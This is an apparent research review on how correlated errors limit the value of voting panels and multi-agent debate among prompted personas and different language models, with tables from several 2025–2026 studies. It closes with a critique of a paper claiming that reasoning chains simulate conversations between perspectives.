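In another case, all three models had the relevant evidence but interpreted it too cautiously. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and more than $200 billion higher in the Senate bill. All three models concluded that the Senate bill would probably meet the threshold. The correct answer was yes, but they answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

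These models had different weights and still made the same mistakes, so personas on a single network should differ even less in theirs. Varying the prompt may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, even when the prompt or sampling temperature was changed.

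### A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measured how often personas make the same mistakes. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with a different persona, judged whether a text supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejected a claim mainly when the text contradicted it or offered no support. The domain expert checked whether the text covered every name, quantity and relation in the claim. The table gives the correlation between their errors on six datasets. The last column applies the formula for effective votes to each row's average.

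| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective votes out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| VitaminC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| SciFact | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| WiCE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.44 |

The personas also read each other's arguments and could then change their verdicts. Ji does not say whether the correlations are based on verdicts from before or after this exchange. If they are based on the later verdicts, the discussion may have caused some of the agreement.

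The advocate and the expert made nearly the same errors on most datasets, despite their different instructions. The skeptic's errors differed clearly from the advocate's on WiCE and SciFact, which contain claims from Wikipedia and from scientific papers, probably because its instructions tell it to require more proof. A strict judge rejects claims that the text only partly supports, while a lenient one accepts them, so they make opposite errors. On Composed, which joins four claims and counts them as supported only if all four are, the panel recognised just 3.8% of the supported cases. Even the lenient persona must have rejected nearly everything, which left little room for different errors.

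A stricter standard can change a persona's verdict, but it adds no knowledge. For example, all three personas might use the same internal score for how well the text supports a claim, with the advocate accepting anything above 0.5, the expert anything above 0.6 and the skeptic anything above 0.8. A majority would then accept a claim exactly when its score is above 0.6, so the expert alone would give the same verdicts as the panel. This is a simplification, because real personas also differ by chance, but it shows how personas can disagree often and still gain nothing from voting.

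Ji also had a program rewrite the persona prompts, in case poor wording was the problem, and tested seven versions on 120 new examples. The best version told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims outright. It raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by correcting seven cases in which the original panel had abstained. The gain is not statistically significant after correction for the seven comparisons, though a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain.

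The remaining errors are stronger evidence that wording was not the main problem. All seven versions failed on the same 49 examples. The best version solved every example that any other version solved, so a vote among the seven could not have beaten it. In 40 of the 49 cases, the panel rejected a claim that the text supported.

### How different models compare

Replacing personas with different models lowers the correlation, but by less than one might expect. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They report latent correlations, which assume that each verdict depends on which side of a cutoff a hidden score falls, and measure the correlation between those scores. Latent correlations are higher than the ρ in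 the voting formula. For example, if two judges each err half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.41.

Between repeated samples from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a vote of three barely reduced the errors. Between open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. Even at that correlation, a panel of unlimited size whose judges are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time, according to Li and Hai's formula.

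In a 2008 study of what they called the crowd within, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that people also benefit from consulting themselves twice. When people estimated a quantity two times, the average of their guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially if the guesses were several weeks apart. A guess from somebody else helped more. These guesses were numbers, and averaging can cancel the errors in two wrong numbers but not in two wrong votes for the same option.

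*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations better fits a story. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The table compares these panels with the three models that settled prediction markets, where ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Accuracies are percentages.

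| Panel | Members | Average ρ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Kota | 3 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 82.9 | 82.4 |

If the models' errors had been independent in Kota's case, the majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, nearly nine points above the best model. It actually gained half a point, and weighting votes by the models' stated confidence gained one. The majority was wrong on 203 questions. On 114 of them, all three models gave the same wrong answer, so no way of counting the votes could have corrected it.

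Comparing a panel with its best member is a strict test, because identifying that member requires the answer key. On MNLI, the panel beat the average judge's score of 67.5% by 4.5 points, so a vote may still help someone who cannot tell which model is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every member.

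In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A right answer with few votes can win only if the wrong votes are split among several options, and here they mostly went to one.

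The shared errors are only in small part due to some questions being hard for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the models' actual vote on MNLI and an independent one, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The models also shared a bias towards the label "contradiction". When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors were giving that label where most people saw no contradiction.

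On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most annotators share would count as correct.

Better models do not seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. Using a measure that corrects for accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

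The benefit of choosing models from different families is less clear. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, even an unlimited panel from one family would be worth 1.9 votes, compared with 2.9 if every judge came from a different family. But Li and Hai found no reliable difference between same-family and cross-family pairs once they controlled for ability and task. Measuring error correlations on questions with known answers is a better way to choose a panel than relying on company names.

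### What reduces shared errors

Adding models to a panel has a modest effect. When Li and Hai enlarged random panels from 3 to 25 models, the combined error rate (the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted) fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims. It fell by similar amounts on programs and trick questions, but rose slightly on mathematical solutions, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance.

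Giving agents different evidence should help when the documents they share cause their mistakes. Ji proposes giving each agent its own documents or search tools but did not test this, and Kota gave all the models the same sources to compare their reasoning, so neither study shows how much separate searches would lower ρ. Voting may also be the wrong way to use what the agents find. If each of three agents has a 30% chance of finding the one article that names Glen Powell as a host, at least one finds it 66% of the time, but two or more do so only 22% of the time. A majority vote would usually discard the discovery, while a system that shared the article with every agent could use it.

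Personas from the same model can also make different errors if they solve the problem in different ways. In the main experiment by Li and Hai, models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, so sampling could produce little variety. When five models reasoned in writing about 200 factual claims, the latent correlation between samples from the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). The correlation between different models that reasoned about such claims was only 0.38. These results are compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. That finding concerns which wrong answer a model gives, and when the verdict is approve or reject, only one wrong answer is possible.

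Writing programs changes the method further. Ma and Zhang's experiment with programs measured accuracy, not ρ, but it is the clearest case here of a model with the same weights using a new method to correct errors that more samples did not.

Cleverer ways of counting votes help less. The standard methods Kohli tried, which weight judges by their estimated reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Li and Hai set the number of approvals a panel needed based on the costs of the two kinds of error. Compared with a simple majority, this reduced the cost of errors by about 20% in panels that included different models, but by only 2% in panels of samples from one model.

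Letting another language model settle a panel's disagreements is risky. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), He, Qiao and colleagues gave different roles to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and let them discuss 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. When GPT-4o judged the transcripts, it overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 percentage points.

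A small statistical classifier did better, with 39 corrections and 9 new errors, a gain of 1.71 points. It used features of the discussion, such as how often members changed their minds and how much support each side received. GPT-4o supplied 8 of the 22 features, but the gain was still 1.43 points without them. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With one cutoff for all datasets, the gain was 1.08 points.

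A check from outside the panel, such as an exact checker, can catch a mistake even when every member makes it. Where no such checker exists, a system can hand doubtful cases to people. In Kota's data, the three models agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. When they agreed with lower confidence, they were right 75.4% of the time.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence when panel members tend to make the same mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than approval by eight of nine judges. This happens when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, because if one judge approves a bad item, the others then tend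 to approve it too.

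## Debate among prompted personas

A majority vote discards what only one persona notices, for example that a word problem gives a price in cents rather than dollars. In a debate, the personas read each other's reasoning before they vote, so the one that noticed can tell the rest. Each round also adds some serial depth. But the same computation could instead be used for more votes, or for one persona to check its own work.

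### The protocol and its variants

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual protocol in 2023:

1. Each of K agents answers the question on its own.
2. In the next round, each agent reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, and keeps or revises its own answer.
3. After T rounds, a program takes a majority vote.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) recounts that Du and colleagues reported significant gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Du's agents were identical copies of one model with the same prompt. Others soon tried to make the copies differ. Tian Liang and colleagues designed a debate that encourages divergent answers, because models otherwise settle quickly on one solution. Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues had a single model play several personas that work on a task together. In other variants, each agent reads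 only some of the other agents' replies, or a central agent combines all the replies.

Many debate experiments still use identical copies of a model without personas. They are relevant here because a panel of personas differs from these debates only in its prompts.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why debate might not help. In their model, each agent has a weight α_k for every possible answer k and gives that answer with probability α_k / Σ_j α_j. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer. This resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

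Suppose that five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their first five answers are right. Adding these gives weights of 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. In a particular debate it may rise to 0.8, if all five answers are right, or fall to 0.3, if all are wrong, but the possible changes average out to zero. Write p_t for an agent's belief in the right answer after round t. Then

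E[p_t | the weights after round t − 1] = p_(t−1).

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

The vote can get slightly worse even though the average agent does not. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time. The debate leaves all five agents with the same belief, which chance has pushed up or down, so their errors are correlated.

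The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when all agents are alike and everyone reads everyone. For agents that differ, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a group-level quantity they call collective intelligence. The more questionable assumption is the update rule, which counts answers and ignores reasons, so a flawless proof adds as much weight as a guess. The theorem therefore describes what happens if models cannot recognise a good argument, but does not show that they cannot.

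In the experiments that accompany the theorem, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. Ferreira and colleagues found a modest gain across 23 models, with agents changing from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But agents can produce such a gain by copying the majority, without weighing arguments. If all five agents in the example did this, each one's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, and the result of the vote would not change.

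Choi and colleagues also changed the update rule so that it favours right answers. They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on seven tests and averaged the results after five rounds:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8 |
| Agents keep an answer that matches the majority | 75.2 |
| Agents adopt the majority answer 30% of the time | 75.8 |
| Vote on the first answers, without debate | 76.9 |
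| Agents keep any answer that is right | 82.9 |

The last rule requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody could use it in practice. The two practical rules improved on ordinary debate mainly by making it more like a vote, but still did slightly worse than the vote.

### What messages can and cannot add

Personas that all receive the same question and documents cannot give one another new evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, states this as a theorem. Let Y be the right answer, X the material that all agents receive, X_1 to X_K the material that each receives privately, and H the transcript of the debate. The mutual information I(Y; H | X) measures how much the transcript reveals about Y to someone who already has X. Agents can write only what follows from their inputs and from random sampling, so

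I(Y; H | X) ≤ I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X).

If the private material adds nothing about Y, both sides are zero. The instruction "You are a cardiologist" is private in this sense, but it contains no facts about the patient.

The theorem assumes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion that X supports. Such a reader would learn nothing new from a mathematical proof either. A real model has drawn only some of those conclusions, and a debate can help it reach more of them. Debate is therefore a way of using computation, and the theorem does not establish whether it works better than voting or longer reasoning.

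### What a debate costs

To compare debate with voting fairly, one has to know how many single samples a debate is worth. Suppose that a sample has a prompt of c tokens and an output of ℓ tokens. A debate with K agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, makes KT calls of this size. In the T − 1 later rounds, each agent also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by c + ℓ gives the number of samples that use as many tokens:

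k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

Here r is the share of a single call's tokens that is output. For five agents and three rounds, k = 15 + 40r. If half of the tokens are output, the debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with Llama 3.1 8B, and it used 19,571 tokens, 22.4 times the 874 used by a single sample. If agents reread all earlier rounds instead of only the previous one, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of rounds.

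Counting every token equally is somewhat unfair to debate, because a network reads its prompt in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, three agents debating for three rounds wrote only 1.06 times as many tokens as nine separate samples, but processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

The same data can show debate helping or hurting, depending on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results of Choi and colleagues over two models and seven tests, and got 0.670 for a single run, 0.715 for five agents after two rounds of debate, and 0.747 for a vote among those agents' first answers. Debate therefore scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single run but about 3 lower than the vote, which took less computation.

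The same preprint re-examines nine published studies covering 516 configurations of communicating agents, some of them debates. The agents beat a single run of the model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these their lead disappeared when the single model was allowed several samples. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the agents scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Against budget-matched baselines alone, they scored 1.2 points lower, but those comparisons came from only two studies.

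These averages are weak evidence of how often communication helps in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study contributed 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also ran a controlled test on 250 difficult exam questions. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The uncertainty range for debate ran from 6.5 points worse than the vote to 3.5 points better, so debate could still have a small advantage. When the program replaced each message with text about a different question, accuracy was 55.0%, so the relevant messages had made little difference.

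### When agents give up right answers

A simple calculation shows how a debate can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change is

(1 − p)·a − p·b.

This is zero at p* = a/(a + b), and accuracy moves towards that value from either side. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, p* is 0.75. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% and then 69.6%. Agents that start at 90% fall to 84% and then 80.4%, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy there are nine right agents for every wrong one, so more agents switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

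The formula treats both probabilities as constant, although in a real debate they depend on how many peers agree. Changed answers do not prove that the agents influenced one another. An agent that ignored its peers and drew a new answer each time, with a 0.6 probability of being right, would correct 60% of its wrong answers and replace 40% of its right answers with wrong ones. Its threshold would be 0.6, the same as its existing accuracy.

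An experiment therefore needs a condition in which agents revise their answers alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, in which the agents either debated or corrected themselves in isolation. In self-correction, each agent received the same request to revise and its own previous answer, but nothing from its peers. Both kinds of team voted at the end. The table gives percentages, with thresholds calculated from the measured rates.

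| Test and model | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Right answers lost in debate | Threshold | One answer | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73.2 | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13.3 | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42.3 | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
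| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

Debate improved on a single answer in exactly the four rows where the single answer's accuracy was below the threshold. This only weakly supports the formula, because the rates come from the same debates. The comparison with self-correction is more informative. Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

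Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, was only partly due to bad advice. When its agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead, they scored 31.3%. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt was therefore enough to lose 17 of the 28 points that separate debate from self-correction. Conformity fits Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard better. Its agents gave their peers' most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time even when each could read only two peers.

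### Agreement on wrong answers

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to study how debate affects agreement. Three copies of the same model either debated or reflected separately for three rounds. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for a third, Llama 3.1 8B. The vote needed only a quarter as many replies. Debate clearly beat reflection only for Llama 3.1 8B, because reflection had made that model's answers worse.

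In all three models, the three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points. When the agents first split two to one and ended the debate in agreement, they settled on the initial majority answer 73% to 83% of the time. On questions they had at first disagreed about, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

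Batra and colleagues also tested at what point the agents changed their answers. They made an agent answer immediately after reading its peers' messages, without further reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the cases where the agent changed its answer during debate, compared with 22.3% during reflection. Much of the reasoning that follows such a change therefore elaborates on an answer the network was already likely to give.

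Peers' reasoning still influences the agent that reads it. In Qwen, messages with the reasoning but not the final answer shifted the reader's preference about twice as much as messages with only the answer. This contradicts the urn model's assumption that agents merely count answers. But this influence helps only if good arguments shift agents more than bad ones do, and the small gains in accuracy suggest the difference is slight.

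Labels also affect a message's influence, which matters for panels where each persona has a title. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds that the model preferred its answer by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Describing it as a tenured professor rather than an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. Personas on one network have no separate track records, so describing a "senior expert" persona as having a strong one gives it unearned influence.

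### Adding personas to the debate

Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest direct test of personas in debate, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Three agents debated for three rounds, with or without personas, and the control was a vote of nine samples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with personas |
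|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate and voting did equally well except on CommonsenseQA, where voting was better. Almost all of debate's gain came from the first exchange of answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

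The personas lowered accuracy, and Ferreira and colleagues asked whether this was because they were too different to understand one another. For each model, they ranked all possible trios from a set of 50 personas by how differently the model represented them internally, then tested eleven trios ranging from the most similar to the most diverse. The most similar trio did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower than debate without personas on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on CommonsenseQA. More diverse trios lost less. The researchers conclude that playing any role takes up capacity that small models need for the task.

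That conclusion may be too broad, because all 50 personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Choi and colleagues tried more conventional roles with Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a panel of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting but only 80.3% after two rounds of debate. On professional medicine questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% after debate. Conventional roles can therefore do better in debate than in a vote, at least on one test with one model.

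Instructing a persona to disagree does not ensure that anyone reconsiders. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two open models discuss 50 political and social questions. When prompted to seek common ground, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies. When prompted to stress-test positions, they did so in 10% to 19%. Yet in every configuration, members ended with the same answer they had started with in at least 92% of cases. Opinion questions have no answer key, so this may or may not be a fault.

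Some of the evidence against debate comes from faulty measurement. Debate transcripts grow with each round, and Ferreira and colleagues found that some filled the context window, the maximum length of text a model can process, leaving the agents no room to answer. The scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed this problem and by 0.06 points afterwards. Debaters also often quote one another, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may credit one persona with another's answer.

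### Where debate has an advantage

Debate should be most useful when agents hold different information. In an extreme case, three agents each receive one random bit and must decide whether the number of 1s is odd. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help, but all three determine the answer. If each agent guesses at random, taking a vote doesn't improve their chances, but they can solve the problem by exchanging messages once.

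Real models are much worse at sharing information than this suggests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When agents saw only some of the criteria, debate succeeded 18.2% of the time and a vote of 30 samples succeeded 1.0% of the time. Both did worse than guessing, which would succeed 25% of the time. In only 6% of cases did every agent mention all of its private criteria. When the agents were given messages copied from unrelated cases, they chose correctly 24.8% of the time, so debate may have beaten the vote merely by making agents abandon their wrong first choices.

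Split information has worked better when a judge decides. Qian cites a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which two models debated and a weaker model judged. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, the judge gave better answers after a debate than when asked directly. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information.

Another possible advantage of teams of different models is that their members make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But across 80 three-model teams, a vote of nine samples from the same mixture was on average 1.04 points more accurate than debate. The best result for debate was a gain of 2.8 points on MMLU, in five-agent teams that used four models, the weakest one twice. Most of the benefit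 of mixing models seems to come from their different answers, which a vote can use without discussion.

Debate may also help when the first answers disagree. Hu and colleagues also tested a debate between two agents with a moderator, under the limit of 960 generated tokens. It beat both voting and a single chain in only one of four combinations of model and test. That was Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require joining several facts, where debate scored 43.7% and voting scored 40.3%. On the 74 questions where three sampled answers all differed, debate corrected 16 errors and introduced 2. On the other 226, it corrected 31 and introduced 35. Ministral 3 8B showed the same pattern more weakly. Debate also used much more of its token allowance on these questions than voting did, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

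A system could therefore vote first and hold a debate only if all the answers differ. This improved on the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. The rule also skips most of the questions where debate would help. For Llama, 31 of the 47 errors that debate corrected were on questions where at least two of the first three answers agreed.

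An outside check can make debate safer by blocking bad changes. In the example with a threshold of 0.75, if a checker lets through 90% of changes to a right answer and 10% of changes to a wrong one, the rates of these changes fall to 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold rises to 0.96. For a fair comparison, the voting system must have the same checker, which it could use to select among its samples.

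Communicating agents outperformed a baseline stronger than a single run, on average, in only one of the nine studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit. That study, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* by Florian Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), compared the best accuracy each method reached with a given amount of compute. With similar compute, communicating agents led by 2 points on average in the two configurations that the audit includes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read these figures from published curves and could not match the compute used on each question. According to Qian, such equal-budget comparisons favour debate or other ways of combining answers at some budgets and self-consistency at others, so there may be no single best method.

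Larger or specially trained models could also do better. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, scored 87% on MMLU when its most diverse personas debated and 83% with a vote of samples, but this is one model on 100 questions. Training could break the symmetry in the urn model, for instance by rewarding agents for changing their answers only when their peers are right. Choi and colleagues mention several attempts to improve debate through training. The 2026 experiments on voting, self-correction and wrong unanimity all used models not trained for debate, so they don't show how models with that training would perform.

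## Several voices inside one chain of thought

In a debate, a program gives each persona its own rollout and passes messages between them. But a single chain of thought can also read like an argument, with lines such as "Wait, that can't be right" or "Another idea". In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim that reasoning models do better than conventional ones because they simulate an exchange between perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and not only because they compute for longer. If they are right, one assistant's rollout already contains the kind of panel that scaffolds are meant to create.

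### Counting signs of conversation

The researchers collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. The main comparisons pair each of two reasoning models with a conventional relative: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in every chain:

- question and answer, where the chain poses a question and later answers it
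- perspective shift, a move to a different idea, assumption or approach
- conflict of perspectives, where the chain disagrees with or corrects something
- reconciliation, where it combines conflicting views

Longer chains have more room for all of these behaviours, so the researchers compared the models on the same problems and controlled for the logarithm of word count. The table gives the remaining difference, in percentage points, in the share of chains that show a behaviour more than once.

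| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the behaviour closest to debate shows no clear difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 2.7 points. The control for length is imperfect. If nearly all of R1's chains are longer than V3's, there are few chains of equal length to compare. Arguing with oneself also makes a chain longer, so the control may remove part of a real difference. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the effects appear both with and without the control.

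DeepSeek-R1's chains were more conversational on harder problems. They averaged 6.6 conflicts on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, but only 0.4 on questions about tracking shuffled objects. Those questions are small versions of the five-cup problem, so a chain can carry out a serial computation with hardly any disagreement. Conflict seems to be more common on problems where the model must choose between uncertain alternatives.

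Kim and colleagues also estimate that social behaviours, including agreement and signs of tension, explain more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. The estimate is based on correlations, and its arithmetic is unclear because they report a total advantage of 0.26 but list four components that add up to only 0.14.

### How a language model found the voices

Gemini also decided how many perspectives, or speakers, each chain contained. For each one, it filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, described the speaker's expertise and assigned it passages from the chain. Judging by the graphs in *A closer look*, reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives per chain and conventional models about 1.4. In DeepSeek-R1's chain for one chemistry problem, Gemini found five perspectives, including an expert who recalls similar reactions and a disagreeable verifier who doubts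 earlier steps.

The instructions to Gemini make such a result likely. They list "but", "wait", "let me check" and a switch from calculation to verification as possible signs of a new perspective, and Gemini must treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. Someone who works out a sum and then checks it can therefore count as two voices, and the second will seem disagreeable because checking means looking for mistakes.

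Some labels also reflect the topic instead of the interaction between voices. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." Gemini marked the line announcing the final version, "I hurled my hatred into the flames", as a show of antagonism. The hostility comes from the original sentence, and no voice is attacking another.

To validate the method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 public debates among two to eight people. Gemini attributed 82% of the tokens correctly when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average is 73% when weighted to match the number of voices Gemini found in the models' chains. Gemini can therefore separate speakers fairly well when there are several. But the debates include no monologues, so they don't test whether Gemini would mistake one self-correcting person for several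 speakers. Transcripts of individuals thinking aloud over a puzzle would be a better test. *A closer look* adds that the personality scores had weaker validation than the speaker counts.

Following earlier work, *When2Think* (2026) treats "Wait" and "Alternatively" as boundaries between successive thoughts in one line of reasoning. Counting such words therefore cannot show whether a new thought or a new speaker has begun.

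### Strengthening a feature for surprise

To find out whether conversation causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into a sum of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Among the 32,768 features for layer 15, they chose one that responds to words like "Oh!", which mark surprise or realisation. About two thirds of its activity occurs in conversations. At every token, they added a multiple s of the feature's direction d to the vector h:

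h′ = h + s·d.

The task was Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. On 1,024 problems, the model scored 27.1% without intervention, 54.8% with s = 10, and 23.8% with s = −10.

Weakening the feature made all four conversational behaviours rarer but lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so the model evidently did not depend on them much without intervention. The doubled score shows what the model can do when the feature is strengthened, which may differ from how it normally gets its right answers.

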